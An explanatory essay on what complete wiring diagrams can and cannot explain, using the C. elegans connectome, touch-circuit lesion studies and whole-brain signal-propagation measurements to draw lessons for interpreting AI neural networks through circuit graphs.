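# Complete wiring diagrams without understanding: what neuroscience suggests about interpreting AI models

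## Wiring diagrams, circuit graphs and what counts as understanding

A wiring diagram shows which parts of a system connect to which. Engineers draw them for chips, and neuroscientists reconstruct them from microscope images of nervous systems. AI researchers now draw comparable graphs of the insides of AI models, hoping to work out how the models arrive at their outputs. Neuroscience has more experience with such diagrams. Biologists have had one for a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, since 1986, and can now assess how much it explained. How far that experience applies to AI models depends on what a given diagram contains and on what one means by understanding, and people use both "wiring diagram" and "understanding" loosely.

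### One graph, several computations

A very small system is enough to show the problem. A single unit receives two inputs, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). It multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. If both strengths are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit computes AND, because the sum is 1 with one input on and 2 with both on. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, either input alone is enough to switch the unit on, so it computes OR. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but the strength of B's connection changes to −1, the unit switches on only when A is on and B is off.

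| A | B | Strengths 1 and 1, threshold 1.5 | Strengths 1 and 1, threshold 0.5 | Strengths 1 and −1, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | off | off |
| 1 | 0 | off | on | on |
| 0 | 1 | off | on | off |
| 1 | 1 | on | on | off |

The drawing is the same each time: two lines running into one circle. There are sixteen ways to assign "on" or "off" to the four input combinations, and with suitable strengths and thresholds this drawing can produce fourteen of them. It rules out only "exactly one input is on" and its opposite. To compute "exactly one", the unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each strength must also exceed the threshold by itself. But then the two strengths together exceed it as well, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

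Systems with different internal settings or structure can produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. For example, strengths of 2 and a threshold of 3 also give AND. Real nervous systems provide many examples both of degeneracy and of the same wiring producing different behaviour, according to *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, an essay critical of the hopes biologists place in brain maps.

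### Neurons and the contacts between them

In a nervous system the units are neurons, cells that receive signals and send their own, often as brief electrical pulses. Two kinds of wired contact join them. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases transmitter molecules, which bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and make it more or less likely to fire. At a gap junction, channels in the two cells' membranes line up to form a pore, and current flows directly between the cells, usually in either direction. *Electrical Synapses* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) gives the example of the crayfish, where the second neuron responds within a fraction of a millisecond. A line on a wiring diagram may therefore stand for a one-way chemical effect or a two-way electrical one.

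Neurons also affect one another in ways that a map of contacts doesn't show. Some release molecules, such as neuropeptides, that diffuse through the tissue and act on cells with no wired contact to the sender, which is called extrasynaptic signalling. Released chemicals can also change how neurons and synapses behave while the wiring stays the same, which is called neuromodulation. In the two-input example, this would be like lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, which turns AND into OR without changing the wiring. A neuromodulator may take a neuron from silence to steady firing to rhythmic bursts, and *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* treats such a switch as likely to alter the activity of the whole circuit. In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), the neurobiologists Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder asked what one needs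 to know beyond connectivity, and their answer included neuromodulation and the dynamics of the neurons themselves.

A connectome is the wiring diagram of a nervous system. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe it as a three-dimensional map of every neuron and every synapse in an animal's brain. In practice, maps vary in what they record. Most come from electron microscopy, and *Disentangling how the brain is wired* lists electrical synapses and diffusing signals among the things it misses. The diagram of the worm *C. elegans* does include electrical synapses (gap junctions), and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* analyses them alongside the chemical synapses. The much larger maps of fly brains consist mainly of chemical synapses.

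### Weights, activations and features

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are made up of a very large number of simple connected units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs much as the two-input unit does, but usually with a graded response instead of a sharp threshold. A weight is the strength of one connection, and it can be positive or negative. An activation is the value a unit takes on a given input, so activations change with each new piece of text while the weights stay fixed.

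Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights over a great many examples; they don't choose the weights by hand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. Large language models have far more weights than that.

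A person can learn very little from a list that long, so researchers look for bigger units of explanation. A feature is a pattern of activations that tracks something a person can name, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a bracket is still open. A circuit graph shows how a model's features or components affect one another, and an attribution graph is a circuit graph for a single prompt.

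AI models differ from brains here because their developers already have the full wiring diagram, in the form of the weights. Researchers derive a circuit graph from the weights and activations, and its nodes depend on which features they picked out.

### What "complete" can mean

Someone who calls a wiring diagram complete may mean that it lists all the connections, that it also gives their strengths and signs, or that it contains everything needed to run the system, including how each part responds to its inputs.

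For the two-input unit, the connections alone leave fourteen possible functions. Knowing that both strengths are 1 reduces these to four: always on, OR, AND and never on. The threshold is needed to tell which of the four the unit computes.

Most connectomes sit near the bottom of this scale. Kyllmann and Keesey, who are enthusiasts for these maps, call them necessary but not sufficient, and warn that the number of synapses between two neurons is not a direct measure of how strongly one affects the other. They say a connectome, which records one animal at one moment, also cannot specify the excitability of the cells, the state of neuromodulation or changes to synapses over time.

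AI models give researchers the most complete access. Lillicrap and Kording note that after training, researchers have the full set of weights and every elementary operation, and can inspect any activation they like. A circuit graph of the same model may contain much less, because the people who derive it can leave out parts of the computation. Having the complete wiring of an AI model is therefore quite different from having a complete circuit graph, which takes further work to derive.

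### Marr's levels of analysis

Even a description good enough to run the system can leave open which logical function a unit performs. If the AND unit, with its threshold of 1.5, sits in a machine whose designer uses 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", its output is "yes" whenever at least one input is "yes", which makes it an OR. Its connection strengths and threshold are the same, but the rest of the machine uses the signals differently.

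David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT, introduced the terms neuroscientists still use to discuss what counts as understanding. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one has to understand an information-processing device, and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect a bill to meet the conditions that define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal numerals and the schoolroom method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow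 the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors, and Marr mentions a computer built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to work out the others. Marr tied neuroanatomy mainly to the physical level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. His position was less harsh than this comparison, since he accepted that wiring and interactions can explain *how* certain cells in the visual system behave as they do. But explaining why the cells should respond in that pattern and no other takes a theory of what early vision has to compute.

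An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels. It included a separate level between the algorithm and the basic components, for mechanisms such as adders and memories. A good circuit graph of an AI model would belong roughly at that level. The weights correspond to the hardware, and a graph of named features is an attempt to work up from the weights to the algorithm. It succeeds only if the features are the quantities that the model actually computes with.

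### Four tests of understanding

People who say they understand a system can support that claim in different ways. They can predict what the system will do in new conditions. They can predict the effect of an intervention on one of its parts, or repair or rebuild a part. They can also give an account short enough for someone else to reason with. These tests are kept separate mainly because passing one doesn't guarantee passing another.

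New conditions matter because a list of past results is enough to predict what happens under old conditions. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic, who knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate, and that a faulty thermostat can block it. The mechanic can therefore cope with a breakdown that no rule covers. They think understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, and that we ask people to explain themselves because explanations reveal such a model faster than a long track record does.

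The intervention test rests on a definition of cause that Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take from the philosophy of science: X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with everything else held fixed. In the AND unit, switching A on turns the unit on only if B is on. A is therefore a cause, but an experimenter who only tested it with B off would conclude that it wasn't. Observation without intervention is even weaker evidence. Millière and Buckner give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond was using the word. Likewise, finding information in a model's activations does not establish that the model's output depends on it.

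The repair test comes from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a joke with a serious purpose. Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. About 10,000 papers on it were appearing each year, and the process seemed to grow more confusing with each one. Lazebnik suspected that the problem lay in the methods, and he imagined biologists applying them to a broken transistor radio, which has about a hundred components and which engineers already understand.

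The imagined biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. They remove parts one by one, or fire metal particles at the radios, to see which damage stops the music. One biologist finds a crucial wire, follows it to a long extendable object, and names that object the Most Important Component. A rival finds a graphite object that also seems essential and proves that the radio can play without the first one. The two disagree until a third researcher discovers the switch that determines which object the radio needs. By the end, they have a catalogue of every part and connection, and a record of what happens when each part is missing.

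Biologists could sometimes fix Lazebnik's radio. If a part is black and smells burnt, replacing it will probably work. But the radio also has tunable components, and when several of these are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections reveal the fault, just as the connections of the two-input unit don't reveal its threshold. Lazebnik thought an engineer could still fix the radio, because engineers share an exact notation. Their diagrams give the capacitance of each capacitor, and a trained reader can recognize an amplifier in a device they have never seen before.

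So Lazebnik is asking for better diagrams, and using the essay against diagrams as such would misread it. He even admits that the real radio stayed broken partly because its circuit diagram had gone missing. The essay is only a thought experiment, but it inspired Jonas and Kording (2017) to run a real experiment on a chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They also describe a more demanding version of the test, in which someone understands a part when they can specify its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other well enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

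That leaves the short account. Lillicrap and Kording make compactness a condition of any understanding that humans have so far managed. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no known equivalent, and the people who wrote instruction books for it largely failed to boil the game down. Queloz and Beckmann put the idea of compression into a formula. Let *L(D)* be the number of bits needed to write out some data as they stand, *L(M)* the bits needed to write out a model, and *L(D|M)* the bits needed for whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if

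*L(M)* + *L(D|M)* < *L(D)*

Kepler's three laws condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by using abbreviations, but nobody would have learned any astronomy from it, so a short description isn't enough for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording mention image-recognition networks that researchers had compressed to about 100,000 parameters, and people understood the small versions no better.

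A perfect simulation is the clearest case of something that passes some tests of understanding and fails another. Its owner can run it to predict behaviour in new conditions, or delete a part and run it again to predict the effect of an intervention. It may even help with repairs, by trial and error. But its owner may still be unable to explain how the system works. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, recalls an old remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, or better, the same cat. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about language models. They say that one could in principle write out a whole model as one enormous mathematical function, and that this alone would explain nothing about why it behaves as it does in a particular case.

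The opposite failures are just as common. The biologist who replaces the burnt component has repaired the radio without understanding it. Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be, but predicting which orbit it would take after a shove requires Newton's laws. A short account can also feel right and be wrong. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding, which is a good reason to put any neat story about a circuit through the prediction and intervention tests as well.

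Researchers disagree about how much weight the short account should carry. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network that performs well in a complicated world has to store much of that complication, so no brief description of it could work. They would rather study how such systems learn, since the learning rules fit on a few pages. Thompson objects that what counts as intelligible changes with scientists' skills and tools, and that a fixed taste for simplicity could lead them away from a true but complex explanation. Both sides can agree that in 2019 researchers could inspect all of a trained network's weights and that, as Lillicrap and Kording reported, nobody they knew felt able to say how such a network told a cat from a dog.

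## The worm's wiring diagram of 1986 and what it explained

In the early 1960s Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist who had helped to discover how genes carry information, set out to study the nervous system with the same genetic methods. He needed an animal that bred easily, behaved in interesting ways and had a nervous system small enough that every synapse could be described. Fruit flies have about 100,000 neurons, which was too many, and slime moulds have none. *C. elegans*, a transparent worm one millimetre long that eats bacteria, has about 300, and every individual has the same ones. The geneticist Scott Emmons recounts in *The beginning of connectomics* (2015) that the first specimen gave a poor image because it was a dauer larva, a juvenile form with an impenetrable skin, but Brenner liked the species enough to ask for a second try.

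Brenner expected a complete wiring diagram to split one hard problem into two: how genes build the nervous system, and how the nervous system produces behaviour. His plan, as he described it in 1973, was to collect mutants that behaved oddly and see what had changed in their nervous systems. According to Emmons, it was clear that a description of the structure would not be enough, but nobody could interpret the mutants without one. Brenner also wanted the description to be complete, so that no sceptic could explain away a result by suggesting a wire the diagram had missed.

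### Eight thousand photographs

Cell membranes and synapses are too small to see in a light microscope, so the work required an electron microscope and very thin slices. Nichol Thomson, Brenner's microscopist, cut worms into sections about 50 nanometres thick. John White, a physics graduate who joined in 1969, built a computer system for tracing nerve fibres from one slice to the next. The machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough, so White and Eileen Southgate, a technician, traced the fibres by hand. They labelled each fibre on a large photographic print, found the same fibre on the next print, and continued through about 8,000 prints. Then they followed every fibre again and listed its synapses. Each synapse should have appeared twice, once in the list for each fibre it connected, so they re-examined any that appeared only once.

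Mapping the worm's nervous system took 15 years. In *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) reported 302 neurons, which they sorted into 118 classes by shape and connections. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where a neuron contacts a muscle. The paper filled 340 pages under the running title "The Mind of a Worm". Its editor at the Royal Society, who also reviewed it, left the neuron-by-neuron maps unchanged because "few will read the detail".

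White and colleagues made the diagram by combining partial reconstructions from several worms, including a male for a stretch of the rear body. They could do this because the neurons matched closely wherever two reconstructions overlapped.

White and colleagues were frank about what their photographs could not show. Some synapses faced two or three neighbouring cells, and it was unclear which of them received the signal. The images did not show whether a synapse excited or inhibited its target, and peptides that act at a distance would leave no visible contact. For example, lesions (removing a part to see what changes) had shown that worms need the HSN neurons to lay eggs, yet the photographs showed hardly any synapses onto HSN. The researchers suggested that HSN might itself be a sensor, or that its main input might be a chemical from elsewhere in the body. In general they avoided such guesses,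 though they admitted to "an almost irresistible desire to speculate". They wrote that knowing the structure "does not in itself provide any answers" about how the network functions, but that it allows people to ask more specific questions.

### Corrections and additional worms

Biologists later learned to make living neurons glow, and when they used this to check the tracing, they found a single error, according to Emmons. The omissions were more serious. White and colleagues had left a gap among the motor neurons of the ventral cord, the main nerve bundle along the worm's belly, and other scientists had filled it by assuming that a few well-traced neurons were typical of the rest. Lav Varshney and colleagues replaced those assumptions with new tracings in 2011, in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. Their diagram covers 279 neurons and leaves out the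 20 in the worm's throat and three that make no synapses with other neurons. They warned that it still lacked some chemical synapses and probably many gap junctions, which are hard to see in conventionally prepared tissue.

In 2019 Emmons's group published maps of both sexes, with a measure of the strength of each connection. The hermaphrodite, which White and colleagues had mapped, again had 302 neurons, and the male had 385. Scientific American's *Worm Wiring Diagram May Help Us Understand Our Own Nervous System* reports that the sexes differed even in circuits with no direct role in reproduction, and that Emmons could not yet explain why.

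In 2021, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues compared eight genetically identical worms of different ages, from larva to adult. As much as 40% of the connections differed between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps Can Predict Behaviors*. This conflicts less than it seems with White and colleagues' description of the structure as "essentially invariant", because the connections that varied were mostly weak and the strongest ones were consistent. But an explanation that relies on a weak connection may be true of one worm and not another.

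### From a touch to a movement

A worm moves backwards when stroked near the head with a fine hair, and forwards when stroked near the tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced the pathways responsible. They read the connections from electron micrographs, then used a laser to kill the precursors of chosen neurons and watched how the animals behaved. The circuit has six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons that connect them to the motor neurons, and 69 motor neurons that drive the muscles.

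The receptors are long fibres just under the skin, filled with unusually large protein tubules. Their position and structure suggested that they sensed touch, and worms without them did not respond to a stroke from an eyebrow hair. The ALM pair and the single neuron AVM cover the front of the body, and the PLM pair covers the rear. The sixth receptor, PVM, looks much like AVM but connects mainly to a different neuron, and it seems to have no part in the response.

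The receptors pass their signals to command interneurons, so called because they control which set of motor neurons is working. The command interneurons for backward movement, AVA and AVD, connect to the motor neurons DA and VA, and those for forward movement, AVB and PVC, connect to DB and VB. In the motor neurons' names, D stands for the dorsal muscles along the worm's back and V for the ventral muscles along its belly.

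| | Touch near the head | Touch near the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Touch receptors | ALM, AVM | PLM |
| Command interneurons | AVA, AVD | AVB, PVC |
| Motor neurons | DA, VA | DB, VB |
| Movement | backward | forward |

Experiments that killed neurons with a laser confirmed much of this. Newly hatched larvae needed their DB neurons to move forwards and their DA neurons to move backwards. VA and VB neurons develop later, and White and colleagues assigned them the same roles as DA and DB respectively because they have the same inputs and similar shapes.

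A worm moves by bending from side to side, so the muscles on one side must relax while those on the other contract. Two more classes of motor neuron, DD and VD, receive signals where other motor neurons contact muscle on one side of the body, and send output to muscle on the opposite side. White and colleagues inferred from this layout that DD and VD inhibit the opposite muscles. The photographs couldn't confirm the inhibition, but other evidence did. *Ascaris*, a related worm 10 centimetres long, is big enough for researchers to record from its neurons with electrodes, and its equivalents of DD and VD are inhibitory. A *C. elegans* mutant with disorganised DD and VD neurons gets shorter when tapped on the head, instead of backing away, because the muscles on both sides contract together.

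Another mutant, *unc-4*, comes close to what Brenner had hoped for, because a single gene explains its faulty wiring, which in turn explains its faulty behaviour. The worm swims forwards normally but curls up when touched on the head. Emmons recounts that White found its ventral motor neurons for backward movement had lost their usual input and were receiving input from the forward command interneurons instead.

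Brenner's group examined about 30 genes whose mutations made worms uncoordinated, and biologists now know what protein each gene makes. Mutations in eleven of the genes clearly alter the structure of the nervous system. Another eight genes make components of synapses, and the other eleven make proteins that all cells use. So a worm can lose its coordination because its synapses work badly, even if they are all in the right places.

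The account of the touch circuit does well on the tests of understanding described earlier. It predicts what happens when someone removes a part, and it is short enough to fit in a small table. But it explains only a reflex, and that reflex already involves 85 neurons, more than a quarter of the worm's total.

### Predicting which neurons matter

Chalfie and colleagues traced a route and then tested it, but most of the network has too many routes for this method to work. Removing any single class of neurons from the adult's diagram still leaves a path from the touch receptors to every muscle. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for subtler effects than a broken path. They used ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system by choosing its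 inputs.

They described the worm, near a resting state, with two linear equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*,  *y* = *Cx*

Here *x* lists the activity of every neuron and muscle, and *A* represents the wiring. *B* marks the touch receptors, which receive the outside signals *u*, and *C* selects the muscles, whose states are *y*. A set of muscles is controllable if, for any combination of states, some choice of *u* can bring the muscles to it.

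A path to a muscle does not guarantee independent control of it. Suppose one neuron drives two muscles, the first twice as strongly as the second, and nothing else affects either. Any signal through that neuron changes the first muscle twice as much as the second, so no signal can set the two independently. More generally, *m* independent signals can independently control at most *m* muscles. Yan and colleagues calculated that 89 of the 95 muscles in their diagram were independently controllable in an intact worm. They then deleted each of 103 neuron classes in turn and recalculated.

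Deleting any one of nine neuron classes lowered the number of muscles that could be controlled independently. Earlier experiments had implicated eight of these classes in movement. The ninth was a single neuron, PDB, which nobody had linked to movement. It is one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles. Without PDB, signals can still reach all seven, but only four can be controlled independently instead of five.

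Yan and colleagues killed PDB in 43 worms and compared them with 35 that had gone through a mock operation. Worms sometimes make a very deep bend to change direction, usually towards the belly. In the comparison group, 81.9% of these turns were towards the belly, against 63.8% in the worms without PDB. The analysis also predicted that losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 would matter and that losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 would not, although biologists had thought all the DD neurons were wired in much the same way. The experimenters killed four of the six, one per worm. Worms without DD04 or DD05 moved their tails less, while those without DD02 or DD03 showed no significant change. The DD03 and DD04 groups had only about 20 worms each, so the negative result for DD03 is the weakest of the four.

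These predictions came from the wiring, without recordings from any neuron, and they are good evidence that a connectome can reveal something nobody had noticed. They also depended on revisions to the map. White and colleagues had seen no synapses onto PDB, so on their map it could not have relayed anything from the touch receptors.

The method's predictions are quite limited, however. It identified PDB as important for controlling muscles, but the experimenters had to watch the worms to learn that it affects the direction of deep turns. They also tested worms crawling freely on food, although the calculation concerned the response to touch. The first analysis missed AVB, AVD and PVC, three of the four command interneurons in the touch circuit. Yan and colleagues found them only when they repeated the calculation with the motor neurons as the target instead of the muscles, which brought the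 total to twelve neuron classes.

The diagram has errors, so it is reassuring that the predictions for PDB and the motor neurons held when the researchers randomly altered as many as 100 of its links. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that, even with a correct list of links, their method could not distinguish two behaviours that start at the same sensory neurons and end at the same muscles. For that they would need accurate connection strengths or recordings of activity.

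### Choices and learning

Worms do much more than flinch. They follow chemical gradients to food and avoid liquid that has held predators, and males will leave food to look for a mate. Many of these activities exclude one another, so a worm must constantly choose between them. Worms can also learn and remember, because if they lose their food they go back to the saltiness and temperature where they last found it. Brenner did not think worms learned anything, and said so to a young colleague who wanted to study the question.

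Most of this behaviour depends on the nerve ring, a dense band of fibres around the throat that is the nearest thing the worm has to a brain. Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent there. The diagram showed a general flow from sensory neurons to muscles, but with so many cross-connections that a few steps led from almost any neuron to almost any other. The behaviour is also less predictable than a reflex. A worm looking for food alternates between runs and turns, and although one can predict that it will turn more often when conditions get worse, one can't predict when it will make each turn.

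Researchers have made progress on these behaviours by combining the map with other measurements. In 2021 Vladislav Susoy and colleagues recorded neural activity in eight mating worms and mapped the recordings onto the connectome. The patterns were consistent enough to predict the behaviour of a ninth worm. When the team killed one of the five neurons involved in turning, the move in which the male wraps itself around its mate, the worm could no longer turn. Other groups have stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, mapped its neuropeptide signals and built simulated worms.

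Nobody has yet derived all of the worm's behaviour from the map, including how it chooses between activities and how it learns. Morone and Makse (2019), in *Symmetry group factorization reveals the structure-function relation in the neural connectome*, found symmetries in the locomotion circuit that sort its neurons into groups matching their broad functions, but wrote that the principles by which structure determines function are unknown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also calls the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved, but cites growing evidence that wiring predicts some of the activity. For example, highly connected "hub" neurons are closely tied to coordinated rises and falls in activity across the brain, and inhibiting several of them disrupts that pattern.

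### Was the map worth making?

Neuroscientists were indifferent to the map at first. White felt that a 1983 talk about it "went down like a lead balloon". The argument over the map's value became public much later, when some researchers proposed mapping the human brain and others cited the worm as a warning.

In a 2012 debate at Columbia University, Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, argued against Sebastian Seung, then at MIT and the best-known champion of connectomes. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* quotes him as saying that the worm's wiring diagram had not "materially enhanced" anyone's understanding of the worm. He granted that people had built many elegant experiments on it, but said that "that connectome by itself has not explained anything" and that there was still no comprehensive model of how the nervous system produces behaviour.

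Worm researchers disagreed. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University said that biologists had learned much of what they knew about the worm's rapid behaviours through the connectome, and that her laboratory consulted it for every experiment. Martin Chalfie called it "absolutely critical" to the work on touch, because nobody would otherwise have known which cells were connected. Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan, who had discovered that four of the worm's neurons respond to light, thought that nearly every study of the worm's behaviour had benefited from the connectome. All three had built their careers on the worm and could be expected to defend its connectome, but the touch circuit supports their view.

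Movshon was wrong if he meant that the map contributed nothing to any explanation. Lesions alone would have produced only a list of the neurons that worms need to move away from a touch, much like the catalogue of missing parts compiled by Lazebnik's imaginary radio repairers. The map showed how those neurons connect skin to muscle, so it did more than tell Chalfie where to aim the laser. White and colleagues also worked out the role of DD and VD from the layout first, and evidence from mutants later confirmed it.

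Movshon's words "by itself" point to a much better claim, that the map was not enough. Even for the touch circuit, researchers needed lesion experiments, and they needed evidence from another species to support the inhibitory role of DD and VD. For behaviours that depend on the nerve ring, they needed recordings of activity and knowledge of the chemicals that neurons release. Hardly anyone on the other side disputes this. Oliver Hobert, who studies the worm at Columbia, compared the connectome to a road map that shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving.

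It is harder to say how much depended on the map being complete. The touch circuit takes up only part of it, and White and colleagues had published the wiring of the ventral cord separately ten years earlier. A complete map is mainly useful for ruling out hidden connections, as Brenner intended, but it cannot rule out signals that travel outside the wiring, a possibility White and colleagues had already raised for egg-laying.

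Bargmann was closer to Movshon than to Seung on whether to spend a great deal of money on larger maps. She opposed a "Manhattan Project" for connectomes because biologists were "not quite good enough at reading them".

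## Measuring how signals travel through the worm

The simplest explanation for the gap between the worm's wiring diagram and its behaviour would be missing data. The 1986 photographs show where neurons touch, but one neuron's effect on another depends on much more than that. If missing data is the only problem, collecting it should close the gap. Biologists have collected much of it since 2021, and it fits the wiring diagram better than it first seemed to.

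### What anatomy leaves out

Photographs do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target, so researchers try to infer this from gene activity, which shows which transmitter a neuron makes and which receptors its partners have. These inferences can be wrong, and Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the neuron AFD as an example in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also sends a peptide signal.

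Anatomy is also a poor guide to timing, because two synapses that look alike may act at very different speeds. Some receptors are channels that open as soon as a transmitter binds to them, while others act through a chain of reactions inside the cell.

How signals travel also depends on the worm's condition. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023) links changes in behaviour and internal state to widespread changes in brain activity in freely moving worms. Because worms can learn even during a one-minute trial, *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that a map of connections averaged over many trials cannot explain how neurons change behaviour over seconds or minutes. Neurons also send extrasynaptic signals, which do not travel through the wiring.

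### Stimulating one neuron at a time

One way to find out which neurons affect each other is to record all of them and look for activity that rises and falls together. This became practical in 2021, when Eviatar Yemini and colleagues published NeuroPAL, a colour code for the worm's neurons. Researchers could now identify the neurons in a whole-brain recording and compare their activity with the connectome. They found no correlation between the two. According to *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, some biologists could not believe this, while others thought it as natural as the difference between hardware and software. A second team got the same result a year later.

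Such comparisons are limited because they cover only neurons that happen to be active during the recording, and because a third neuron may be driving two that are active together. Andrew Leifer, a physicist at Princeton University, had meanwhile found that the connectome suggested possible mechanisms for one circuit after another but didn't show how signals flowed through them. In an article from the Simons Foundation (2022), Leifer recalled the team thinking, "Why don't we just measure all functional connections across the brain".

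In work led by Francesco Randi, Leifer's group engineered worms in which every neuron carried a protein system that excites it under purple light and another protein that glows more brightly when calcium levels rise, as they do in an active neuron. The researchers held a worm still under a microscope, aimed a light pulse of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at a single neuron, and filmed the other neurons in the head. They repeated this every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, usually choosing the next neuron at random.

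Randi and colleagues repeated the procedure in 113 worms and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. They judged a pair functionally connected if stimulating the first neuron changed the activity of the second consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. A separate test identified pairs that were reliably non-connected. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed the test for a connection. Many of the rest could not be classified either way, because some pairs had been tested only once and responses often varied between worms and trials.

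Some of the measured connections matched the wiring diagram and added to it. Stimulating the neuron AVJ excited AVD, a command interneuron for backward movement in the touch circuit. AVJ has chemical and electrical synapses onto AVD, but biologists had previously linked AVJ to egg-laying and forward movement.

Directly wired neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were not functionally connected. A connection may appear to have no effect only because it needs a second input, as each input to the AND unit does. Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time, and they note that finding such interactions would require stimulating several together.

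The engineered worms were also slower than ordinary ones, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15. During the experiment they could hardly move at all, so the measurements could easily have missed signals that depend on movement.

### Checking the measurements against the map

A measured response may have travelled by every route between two neurons, but a synapse count describes only their direct connection. To compare the two fairly, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the connection strengths from the connectome, estimated the signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and calculated the change in voltage, Δ*V*, in the others.

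Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger measured one. But many pairs that should hardly have responded at all responded strongly. To score the overall agreement, the researchers fitted a line

Δ*F*/*F*₀ = *m*Δ*V*

where Δ*F*/*F*₀ is the relative change in a neuron's brightness and *m* is a single scaling factor. They reported the fit as *R*², a standard measure that compares the prediction's errors with those of a very crude alternative, guessing the average response for every pair:

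*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and the crude guess scores 0. The simulation scored below zero, so it did worse than the crude guess.

This can happen because the line has to pass through zero. Suppose three pairs respond with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and the simulation predicted 1, 0 and 0. The best scaling factor is 3, which gets the first pair exactly right but leaves the other two predictions at zero. The squared errors add up to 0 + 16 + 25 = 41. Guessing the average, 4, every time gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so *R*² is 1 − 41/2, or −19.5. A negative score is therefore compatible with a simulation that gets some things right, and is what one would expect if the simulation predicted no response for many pairs that do respond.

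The estimated strengths and signs of the connections might have been wrong, so Randi and colleagues replaced them with the values that best fitted the measurements, still allowing only connections in the map. The simulation then matched the measurements better, but still poorly. Either some signals were travelling outside the wiring, or the simulation had other faults.

Measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring diagram did. Randi and colleagues recorded unstimulated worms and noted which neurons were active together. Synapse counts predicted these correlations badly, and the simulation did somewhat better. The best predictions came from the measured responses, which the researchers had turned into formulas for how activity in one neuron produces activity in another over time. These formulas include the sign, strength and timing of a signal,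 whatever route it took.

### Signals outside the wiring

Neurons pack neuropeptides and some other signalling molecules into dense-core vesicles, small containers that release their contents both at synapses and elsewhere. Worms with a defective *unc-31* gene have trouble releasing these molecules. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 of these mutants and found a smaller proportion of functional connections. The wiring-based simulation also matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms.

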